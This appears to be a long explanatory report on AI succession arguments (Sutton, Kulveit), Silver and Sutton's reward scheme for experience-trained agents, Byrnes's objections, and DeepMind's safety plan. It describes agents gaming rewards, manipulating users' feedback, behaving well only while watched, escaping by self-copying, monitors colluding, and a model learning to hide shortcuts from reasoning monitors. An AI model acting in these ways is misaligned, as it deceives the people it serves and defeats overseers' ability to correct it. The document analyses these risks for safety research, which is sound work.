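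Decentralization is also in tension with the fourth step, because a decentralized world may not stay decentralized if power flows to the most intelligent agents. Sutton's best answer comes from his discussion of digital minds. He told Patel that if an AI sends out copies to learn and then absorbs what they bring back, the returning knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that change or destroy it. This risk might limit how much an AI can grow this way and keep any single mind from absorbing all the others. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence should be wary of digital minds whose goals it cannot inspect, and humans would seem to have at least as much reason for caution.

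### Patel's objections and Sutton's concessions

Patel objected that kinship is not enough, because people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though the Nazis were human. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over the powerful, and that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad". This is a fair reply to someone who believes that ordinary people are in control now, but it does not answer the worry about what the new rulers would be like. Today's rulers also need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some protection that they might lose under AI.

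Patel then pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should have asked what kind of change it would be. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against a feeling of "entitlement" from having been here first. He recommended focusing on local goals, such as one's own life and family, because people who try to impose a plan on the whole future will come into conflict.

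That advice suits most people better than it suits AI researchers, whose personal goal may be to build superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* similarly argued that if everybody simply pursues their own desires, researchers will build powerful AI because they want to, and the AI may then take over because of what it wants.

Patel's last suggestion was that people should give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel replied that people teach their children honesty and integrity without having settled what true morality is. Sutton then accepted the comparison with teaching children general principles, and added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. In Toronto,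 he had also conceded that unrestricted autonomy would not suit some AI systems, such as self-driving vehicles.

The condition that succession be voluntary is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is inevitable. Consent means little unless people can refuse. If most people refused succession, either it would not happen or somebody would impose it on them.

Sutton could reply that succession will consist of many small, voluntary choices. The shipping companies chose to use AI, and so did their customers. But the last company had to adopt it or close, and nobody was asked about the overall result. The LessWrong commenter noted that humans could gradually lose power this way without any violation of property rights. So a weak version of Sutton's condition would permit almost any peaceful succession. A strong version, in which people can turn down the whole change, would require a way to decide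 collectively, and he would probably see that as central control.

### Kulveit's criticism

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, is a more sustained attack on views like Sutton's. Kulveit thinks these views spread because they relieve discomfort. People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous but want to see themselves as good, and a story in which humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable removes the conflict. Kulveit lists Sutton's remark that "We don’t treat our children as machines that must be controlled" among the ideas such stories draw on.

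This is a weak objection to Sutton, because a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit accepts that the explanation does not address whether the belief is true. An appendix to the essay has stronger counter-arguments.

One objection is that successionists switch between two claims. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The bold claim is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Sutton's four steps show at most that some form of succession may happen, yet he asks for courage and pride now, before anybody knows which form is coming. He told Patel that bad outcomes are possible, so he does not hold the bold claim without qualification. But then his advice to embrace succession should depend on which form it takes.

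Kulveit also argues that people are not yet in a position to decide on a handover. Humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and could still choose to hand over then, whereas a mistaken handover might be impossible to reverse. Sutton's view overlaps somewhat with this, because his idea of succession includes augmented humans. He could add that waiting would do harm too, since people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. That is a good reason to use AI in medicine but a weak one for giving up power. His better reply is that no authority exists to make everyone wait, so careful developers who paused might lose their lead to careless ones. The disagreement here is mostly about whether governments can coordinate.

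The final objection concerns legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, and Kulveit thinks that succession could happen mainly through force or trickery. Sutton rejects force, and if AI systems are fellow citizens, human children still have a share of the future, though it is less clear how large. A digital citizen could make a million copies of itself, so a rule of one vote per citizen would give control to whoever copied fastest. Sutton would need a different rule, and people would have to agree on it while they still had the power to insist on it.

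### Oak Lab and Sutton's dates

When Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026, he spoke mostly about learning algorithms. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wanted "a thorough reworking". He and Javed argue that the world is too big for any system to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep learning while it works. Their algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Cole reported that their long-term goal is an agent that learns and plans on 20 watts of power with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

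According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton thinks large language models cover only about a quarter of intelligence, and he argued in June 2026 that purely generative AI cannot make real scientific discoveries because it cannot evaluate and develop its own results. He thinks more highly of systems that learn from experience. The Shanghai government reported that at the September 2025 conference he gave AlphaProof, an AI system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as an example of their success.

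If an agent could run on 20 watts, a data centre with a billion watts of power could run 50 million such agents, and somebody could run one at home. Governments would then find it much harder to restrict AI by watching large data centres. If Oak Lab succeeds, it will make the first of Sutton's four steps harder to prevent.

Sutton also defended openness in the Yicai interview, saying that spreading knowledge about intelligence widely would spread its benefits and that transparency would reduce the risk of misuse. This is plausible where outsiders can find faults and build defences, but less convincing for abilities that are easier to use for attack than to defend against. Oak Lab itself will not publish everything at once. Sutton said it would need to patent some core techniques for a short time to pay for the research.

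His timetable has hardly changed. In July 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that the median estimate for general intelligence was 2040, though it might come 10 years earlier or 20 years later. Yicai reported this as the industry's estimate, but it matches the odds he gave in March 2025, one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Those odds imply that if human-like AI hasn't arrived by 2030, there is about a one-in-three chance it will arrive in the following decade.

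## How does David Silver expect to keep experience-trained agents safe?

Sutton told Patel that an agent's reward function is arbitrary, which leaves open what reward people should give a very capable agent. He had already sketched an answer with David Silver, then at DeepMind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a chapter for an MIT Press book, they predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience, and suggested how users could steer these agents.

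A system that learns from human text can become competent at many tasks, but Silver and Sutton argue that it also needs to learn from experience, because the text does not contain theorems and drugs that nobody has discovered yet. AlphaProof, the mathematics system that Sutton praised in Shanghai, began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn like this outside mathematics too, over months or years, while operating computers and laboratory equipment.

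Experience-trained agents need a reward that doesn't depend on an expert's opinion of their plans. A rater who judges a cake recipe by reading it will mark down a good recipe that looks odd, so the agent cannot get far beyond what the rater understands. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. An agent that teaches a language could be rewarded based on exam results, and one that does climate science based on carbon dioxide levels. A person's report that the cake tasted good is also grounded, because that person has eaten it. Grounded rewards should make some kinds of reward hacking harder, because an agent can more easily fool someone who only reads the recipe than someone who eats the cake.

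### Dangers and protections

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks". An agent that acts alone for months gives people fewer chances to step in. It may also be harder to interpret, because Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. Developers could then no longer look for problems by reading an agent's reasoning. The two men also mention misuse and lost jobs.

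Long-term goals make it harder to know when to intervene. Silver and Sutton point out that an individual action may do harm in the short term and still help to reach the goal. If a health assistant's advice makes someone feel worse for three weeks, a supervisor can't tell from that alone whether the advice is bad or the benefit is still to come.

They also claim some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system may keep behaving in ways that no longer fit. The learning agent could also notice that it is causing distress and change what it does. Real-world experiments take time, which may slow self-improvement. People could also correct a bad reward function by trial and error, before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources.

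When an agent learns to adapt to a broken part, it learns a skill that would also help it get around a safety cut-off. And an agent that notices it is causing distress will change course only if its training has made distress count against what it is doing, so its safety depends almost entirely on the reward function.

### How user feedback would change the reward

Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme in which the user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network then selects relevant measurements and combines them into a single number, the reward. An inner loop trains the agent to increase the reward, and can run continuously on easily collected measurements. The user needs to report only occasionally how satisfied they are, and an outer loop uses these reports to adjust the network so that it rewards whatever leads to more satisfaction.

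The simplest version of such a reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a measurement, such as hours of sleep, and each w is the weight the network gives it. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The outer loop then changes the weights to find the ones whose resulting policy most satisfies the user.

Suppose a health assistant earns one point of reward for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate falls, and one point for each extra hour the user sleeps per night. The assistant can recommend hard training, which means getting up early, or moderate training with an earlier bedtime.

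| | Hard training | Moderate training |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate | 8 beats | 4 beats |
| Change in sleep | 1 hour less | 1 hour more |
| Reward if sleep has a weight of 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Reward if sleep has a weight of 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The assistant starts by recommending hard training. Both measurements are accurate, but the user feels exhausted and rates their satisfaction 3 out of 10. The outer loop has no information about why, so it might try a lower weight for heart rate, a higher one for sleep, or some new measurement. If it raises the weight for sleep above 2, say to 3, moderate training becomes the better choice. The user feels better and gives an 8, so the outer loop keeps the change.

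This user only had to report feeling worse, and nobody needed to write a rule against overtraining. The owner of the bottle robot had to think of each trick and forbid it.

The outer loop would have little information for adjusting a network that combines 100 measurements, however. A user who gives one score a week supplies 52 scores a year, and some of the low ones will be due to a cold or a bad week at work. A company could pool the scores of many users, but each user would then get a reward that suits the average person.

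*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper, had proposed a similar method: learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training an agent to maximize it. In Silver and Sutton's version, the feedback mainly determines which facts about the world should count. They add in a footnote that one could also treat the feedback as the agent's overall objective and the measurements as an "intrinsic" reward that helps the agent reach it, and they cite a 2004 paper on intrinsic rewards that Barto co-wrote. The footnote matters because these two uses of feedback give the agent different reasons to influence the user.

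### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agreed that the most powerful future systems will probably learn from experience, but he thinks nobody, himself included, yet knows what reward would make such a system safe.

Silver begins with ways an agent could game the measurements used to reward it. An agent rewarded for the steps counted by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

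The user could complain, prompting the outer loop to change the reward, but Byrnes argues that an agent whose reward depends on human feedback can gain by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing the people. His examples are violent, but the health assistant could influence its user with one friendly message, such as telling the exhausted user that tiredness is a sign of progress. The reassured user might then give a 7 instead of a 3, and the hard training would continue.

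If feedback is the overall objective, as in the footnote, the assistant has a direct reason to send that message, because it is trying to get a higher score. It could also ask for the score only after the user has had a good night's sleep.

If the two loops are separate, the inner agent earns no reward for a high score. But a low score changes its reward weights, and an agent that can foresee this may still have a reason to interfere. An agent that judges the future by its old weights would see a switch to moderate training cut its reward from 7 to 5, so it avoids losing 2 points by sending the reassuring message. An agent that counts the reward it will actually receive loses nothing in this example, because it gets 7 before and after the switch. It could still gain by nudging the user toward goals that earn reward more easily.

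Even an agent that foresees none of this could end up managing its user. The outer loop keeps whatever weights lead to high scores, including any that happen to make the assistant raise its scores by sending a lot of reassuring messages. Separating the loops makes the incentive less direct but does not remove it. Theorists of universal agents have developed a formal version of this worry, in which the agent seizes its reward channel.

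Byrnes also considers the two-level scheme, supposing that it chooses among reward functions built from 100 measurements. He calls the set of possible functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every one of them would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. He gives examples but no proof. The examples are convincing for an agent that can imprison its user or bribe officials, but they are weak evidence about one that can only send messages and book gym sessions.

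### Why later correction might fail

Developers already correct reward functions by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems, but he thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to take the developers into account. An agent that expects its developers to change its goals could plan around them, most simply by behaving well while anyone is watching.

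The outer loop would then receive good scores, which would not trigger any change. Silver and Sutton rely on people noticing a problem before it becomes a disaster, but a capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to keep them from noticing.

A good reward function might not be enough either. Many agents choose plans using learned estimates of value, like those the bottle robot built up on its way to the canteen. The reward corrects these estimates only after the agent has acted, which is soon enough for most mistakes. But if the agent wrongly estimates that copying itself to another computer is a good idea, the copy may escape before the reward corrects the estimate.

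Byrnes uses addictive drugs to illustrate the gap between reward and learned value. Some people refuse to try a drug that would feel rewarding because they have learned to value other things, and some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the pleasure. These choices are good for the person, but a developer who relied on reward to control an agent would not want the agent to avoid or block its reward in the same way.

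The drug example also makes Byrnes's own conclusion less certain. He writes that if an agent of this kind seems nice, people can be "all-but-certain" that it is pretending, unless somebody invents a new technique. But if learners can come to value things other than their reward, an agent might end up with harmless or even kind goals. Byrnes would say this is unlikely to happen by luck, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it. That is a good argument against relying on their scheme, but it does not make disaster nearly certain.

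### What an agent loses without human data

Byrnes is less worried about the chatbots of 2025. They learned from human text, so they picked up human habits, including ordinary kindness, and he thinks their friendly behaviour is some evidence that they are safe. An agent that learns from its own experience would not pick up these habits automatically. It might understand why people help each other, but it would help only if doing so served its own goals.

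People have social instincts that make kindness rewarding in itself. Byrnes would like to give AI agents similar instincts, but says nobody knows how this part of the human brain works. Silver and Sutton want to reduce the role of human data because it limits what an agent can discover. If Byrnes is right, human data also provides much of the current protection against callous behaviour, and Silver and Sutton's proposal would have to replace that protection.

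In a sequel, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that future reward functions will be written in computer code rather than natural language, which makes it hard to express what people mean. This objection applies only partly to Silver and Sutton's scheme, since their network could take in a user's written complaints. But somebody still has to write the code that changes the reward in response to complaints, and the agent might find a way to exploit that code.

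Byrnes also considers giving agents only short-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent has little reason to seek power, but it also can't make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want. He notes that other DeepMind researchers, working on a training method called MONA, want to avoid long-term strategies that people can't understand. Silver and Sutton see such strategies as a source of discoveries. Both groups could be right, because a strategy that no human would have thought of may be brilliant or dangerous, and a supervisor who doesn't understand it can't tell which.

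### Would companies have to solve the problem anyway?

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested, as a reason for optimism, that companies may have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents, because an agent that fakes its results is not much use.

Byrnes answered that a company could manage with a button that delivers reward. The company could tell an agent to make $1 billion, then press the button only after the money was in the bank and it had checked that nothing was wrong. The agent would get no reward for faking success. He expects this to work until the agent can seize the button. It would also work poorly for safety research, because people might be persuaded by a bad argument about safety and press the button.

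The button is close to what Silver and Sutton mean by grounded human feedback, since a person waits for the results before judging them. Byrnes therefore accepts that such feedback could train useful agents, but he denies that it would keep them safe once they became powerful enough to take control of the feedback. If he is right, a company could profit from such agents without having made them safe, so its sales would not indicate how dangerous they were.

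### Which part of the scheme survives?

Silver discussed the problem on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He described a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being. If its paperclip production began to distress people, it would switch to optimizing a different combination of measurements. He thought this might be safer than existing systems, but he did not "want to claim that we have the answers" and said that an enormous amount of research remained. In their essay, Silver and Sutton also say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

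These caveats don't address the point about hidden faults. Silver assumes that the distress will be visible and that the system will respond to it as intended. Byrnes asks what happens if the agent can hide the distress or keep the system from responding as intended.

The scheme works for problems, such as overtraining, that users notice and report honestly and in time. It would do worse with a painkiller that relieves headaches but damages the kidneys over 10 years, because the user's first reports would be good and the outer loop would encourage further use. It could also miss harm to other people. If a sales agent cheats customers, its user may still be happy with the profits. Silver and Sutton write that signs of "human concern" could change the reward, but they do not say whose concern would count.

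Ordinary checks can close some of these gaps. A doctor who never sees the assistant's messages could examine the user every three months, and a company could ask customers as well as users for feedback. This would catch a good deal of flattery and neglect, as long as the agents can't interfere with the checks.

So Silver and Sutton have a sensible way to adjust agents of limited ability, and it would probably work better than a fixed reward, but they have not shown that it would control a superintelligence. This matters more for Silver than for most researchers, because his company is trying to build one.

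### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026. He was one of the company's first employees and had known its co-founder Demis Hassabis since university, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn reports that Silver's friend Geordie Rose, an entrepreneur, registered Ineffable Intelligence in London in November 2025, and that investors valued it at $5 billion the following April.

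The company is working on a "superlearner". A recruitment listing, Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026), describes this as a system that discovers knowledge purely through its own experience, without human data.

That is more ambitious than the essay in a way that matters for safety. Silver and Sutton's outer loop needs at least a little human feedback. A superlearner could still use such feedback, since Silver and Sutton count a person's reactions as part of an agent's experience. But if it trains mostly in worlds without people, it may be very capable before it meets its first user. The outer loop would then have to correct a strong agent from the start, and Byrnes expects correction to fail in that situation.

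One of the three jobs that Fast AI Jobs listed in November 2026 is in "Simulated Universes", which suggests that the company plans to train agents in simulation. An agent can make terrible mistakes in a simulated world without hurting anyone, and developers can pause it, inspect it and run the same situation again. This protection lasts only while the agent stays inside the simulation, as OpenAI's escaped agent showed in July.

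Simulation also weakens one of the protections that Silver and Sutton claimed in 2025. They expected slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI could improve itself. But a simulated year can pass in minutes, so algorithms tested in simulation avoid that delay. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research.

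Sutton seems to be taking a different approach. He and Javed think the world is too big to learn in advance, and they told Sequoia Capital that it is also far too complex for any simulator. If they are right, a reward that produces good behaviour in simulation may not do so in the real world. Developers would then have to watch the agent closely after release, when its mistakes can hurt people.

Investors and journalists have published much about the company's money, computers and staff. In April, the UK government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), announced that it was backing Ineffable and would give it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. The fund mentioned no safety conditions in its announcement, though the investment agreement may contain some. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google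 would supply the company with computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

In September Kahn described the roles of six new "cofounders". They cover science, reinforcement learning, engineering, computing, fundraising and "mission acceleration", and none is specifically about safety. The three jobs on the November list, in research, platform and simulated universes, are not specifically about safety either. This is weak evidence about what happens inside the company, because it has at most 50 employees, according to Fast AI Jobs, and people with general research titles may well work on safety. Ineffable confirmed the six appointments to Kahn but declined to say more.

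In 2025, Byrnes asked Silver to write his proposed reward function in pseudocode, a plain outline of a program, so that others could look for ways to game it. It is reasonable to ask the same of Silver's company, Ineffable, which could publish the outline without revealing its learning algorithms. Outsiders could then check what happens when an agent learns to influence the people who score it.

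## How dangerous do Google DeepMind's leaders think AI is?

Google DeepMind, Silver's former employer, has published far more about safety than his new company has. Shane Legg was writing about the dangers of superintelligence before he and Demis Hassabis helped found DeepMind in 2010, and in April 2025 the company published a long plan for reducing them. Both men take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously and signed a public statement about it in 2023, though they have spent 16 years building the technology.

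### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Legg devoted most of his 2008 thesis to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, but ended by discussing the consequences of building a superintelligent machine. He wrote that such a machine would come close to "absolute power". He thought careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity.

This worry follows from how Shane Legg and Hutter define intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A machine with far more of that ability than people have could achieve almost any goal, and the definition doesn't require the goal to be good.

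In 2011 an interviewer for the discussion site LessWrong asked Legg how likely it was that "badly done AI" would lead to human extinction, a question later reprinted in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even 5% is a far higher risk than any regulator would accept from an aircraft. Legg may have been assuming that developers would build AI badly, in which case his overall estimate would have been lower.

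Legg also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME that he first made this forecast more than two decades ago. He said he used to bring up the risks of such AI to see how people reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers".

He and 29 others wrote DeepMind's 2025 plan. They give extinction as a clear example of the harm they want to prevent, but don't estimate its probability.

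### What Hassabis means by cautious optimism

Hassabis declined to put a number on the risk when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for one in July 2025, saying that it would imply a precision nobody has. He did say the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He thought the sensible course was to proceed with "cautious optimism", since people could gain or lose a great deal and nobody knows how controllable the technology will be.

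That phrase could describe almost any policy short of stopping. Hassabis was more specific in January 2026, when he spoke at Davos with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic (World Economic Forum, 2026). He thought researchers could solve the technical problem of safety if they had enough time and worked together, but that a race between companies would make this much harder. His optimism therefore depends on conditions that aren't met at present.

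Hassabis also said at Davos that he was "still on the same kind of timeline" for human-level AI, according to a transcript on Versolexis. He expected coding and mathematics to be easier to automate than natural science, where researchers may have to test an answer by experiment.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body, led by the United States, that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Two weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

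Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Hassabis backed him on X, writing that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On 1 December, Hassabis supported the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI regulation and governance very important, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

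By then Hassabis no longer ran DeepMind day to day. *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that he became its chair in August and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over frontier research and Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Nolan (2026) linked the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis's statements since then are good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence of what the company will do.

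### Four kinds of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's plan for addressing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan is for AGI that would match or beat the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts the risks by what goes wrong, because different faults need different remedies.

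| Risk | What goes wrong | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to do harm | A hacker uses it to attack a country's infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions | It gives a wrong answer that it knows will pass inspection | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing it | An agent running a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance | No |
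| Structural risks | People, companies and AI systems interact badly, though no single one is at fault | Shipping companies hand their decisions to AI because their rivals have done so | No |

"Knowingly" here is broad enough to cover a bias the system picked up in training, even if the system never plans to deceive anyone.

Barto worries mainly about mistakes. Shah and colleagues agree with him that ordinary engineering, such as testing and staged release, can greatly reduce them. They leave mistakes out because they think these are much less likely to cause a disaster on the scale they have in mind.

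They leave out structural risks because a developer can't fix them alone, and fixing them often requires new laws or institutions. Even if DeepMind carried out its whole plan successfully, people could still gradually lose power, as in the shipping example.

Reducing one of the two remaining risks can increase the other, because a system that does what its user wants will also do what a terrorist wants. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they think better techniques could avoid the trade-off. DeepMind's plan partly accounts for this with measures such as training models to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use, and restricting dangerous abilities to approved users.

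### Fast progress without sudden jumps

The plan depends on several assumptions. Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep using today's general methods, and they see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They are unsure when very capable AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible. They also think AI could speed up AI research, with each improved system helping to build the next.

Their last assumption is "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly, though not necessarily slowly, as developers put in more computing power, data and research. This lets them prepare for the next few generations of models without preparing for every possible superintelligence.

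For example, suppose that AI gains one level of ability each time total research effort doubles, and that a safety team needs four months to study each level. If effort doubles every year, the team finishes studying each level eight months before the next one arrives. If AIs join the research and effort doubles every month, each doubling still adds one level, but four more levels arrive while the team is studying the first.

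The evidence for smooth progress is fairly good for broad tests. Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen, who found that one could predict scores on such tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but leaps from guessing to more than 90% correct are rare. The two that Shah and colleagues describe each came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

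An error of 20 points could still matter a great deal if a model gained a dangerous ability within that margin. Shah and colleagues also point out that users might find a new way to make a model already on sale much more capable, and safety testing would not have covered the added abilities.

### Two lines of defence

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. This gets harder when the model has more knowledge than the people judging it. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge sees errors they would otherwise miss. Developers would also search for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on those.

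The second line of defense is meant to work even if the first has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal, so they limit its access and monitor its actions. A program that uses little compute could check a million actions a day and pass the 10,000 most suspicious to a stronger model, which might send 100 to people for review.

If each line of defence failed to stop one dangerous act in 10, and the failures were independent, both together would fail to stop one in 100. But the failures may not be independent. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, the same fault in training could make the model misbehave and the monitor fail to report it. Shah and colleagues say that any argument for the safety of a monitored system has to hold up even if the AI systems collude.

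Shah and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing from their plan, which they call "a roadmap rather than a solution". Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and attempts to remove a dangerous ability completely have mostly failed. Developers could argue that the models of 2025 were safe because they were too weak to cause a disaster, but Shah and colleagues warned that this argument "may stop applying soon".

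Google ran into a problem in 2026 that shows how hard it is to combine the two lines. The 2025 plan warns developers to be careful about using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run that had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, but the share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa both helped write the 2025 plan, so DeepMind had already identified the danger when this happened.

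The biggest gap in Shah and colleagues' plan is superintelligence. They think people could use AI to help them oversee a system moderately more capable than they are, but they leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. They hope that each generation of aligned AI will help to align the next. This would work only if the first line of defence, aligning the model itself, succeeds, because a misaligned model might sabotage the research even if it were monitored, and people would struggle to check its work.

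They also set aside "goal drift", in which an agent's goals change as it reasons or learns while in use. One reason they gave was that AI was still much worse than people at learning new skills, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. That evidence was already weak, because OpenAI's o3 had scored as much as 87.5% four months before the plan came out. Setting aside goal drift matters most for the agents that Sutton and Silver want to build, which would keep learning for years.

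### Between alarm and dismissal

Sutton calls people who fear extinction "out of line", while Legg and Hassabis think the fear is reasonable. How the two men differ from people who are more alarmed is less clear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is well within the range Legg gave in 2011.

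DeepMind's leaders differ from the most alarmed people mainly in their view of what a company should do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Shah and colleagues think a careful company can find faults as they appear and fix them in time. They also argue that one company's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead.

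Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same difficulty, which explains how Hassabis can support a slowdown while Google keeps releasing models. But it also means that anyone can support a slowdown without having to act until somebody else enforces the rule.

### A company with a reason to be reassuring

A company that sells AI has an interest in calling AI's dangers manageable, since it would not need a large safety team if they were trivial and should stop if they were unmanageable. Hassabis has called the present the "era of full commercialization", in which DeepMind has to divide its computers between serving customers and training new models, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

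Google's conduct has given critics some support. In April 2025, the month the safety plan came out, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments for such models. Google also did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. It published the safety report later that month, when the public was already using the model.

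DeepMind's founders held these views before they could profit from them, which is the best reply to the charge that their concern is advertising. Legg wrote his thesis when few academics took the subject seriously. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, DeepMind required Google to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of the sale. A start-up that saw safety as advertising would have had little reason to make a demand that might complicate its own sale.

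This is good evidence that Legg and Hassabis are sincere about the danger, but weaker evidence that they are right to call it manageable. People who thought in 2010 that nobody could build superintelligence safely would not have founded a company to build it, so the founders of AI companies are bound to be more optimistic than the average person who has considered the question. Sixteen years of work and a large fortune also make it harder for them to change their minds. And Legg's early estimate suggests that he did not think the problem was under control.

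Some critics instead suspect that companies exaggerate the danger. Fortune (2026) reported on Amodei's argument with Silicon Valley figures who expect AI regulation to end in regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Critics could make the same complaint about Hassabis's standards body, because Google could afford a long approval process more easily than a start-up could.

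A company might gain from overstating or understating the danger of AI, so its motives may be a better guide to what its researchers leave out than to how great the danger is. Shah and colleagues admit many technical weaknesses, which an advertisement would hide. But they treat governance as a separate subject, and so avoid asking whether DeepMind should build such a system before its safety methods work.

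### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Shah and colleagues use a simple model to ask whether AI research could run away by itself. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, then:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, c is the stock of chips and θ (theta) is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much more progress comes from more research, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

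If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, doubling the software's efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%, and progress keeps accelerating. If λ is instead 0.83, doubling efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 11%, and progress gradually slows. Erdil and colleagues, whom the plan cites, estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimate was above 1 for several other kinds of software, but the data were too poor to be sure. Leaving out the time and computing power that experiments need makes the model's predicted progress too fast, while holding the stock of chips fixed makes it too slow.

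In practice, people still do part of the research. If they did a quarter of it and AI finished the rest instantly, research could go at most four times as fast. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that humans remained involved as some parts became automated.

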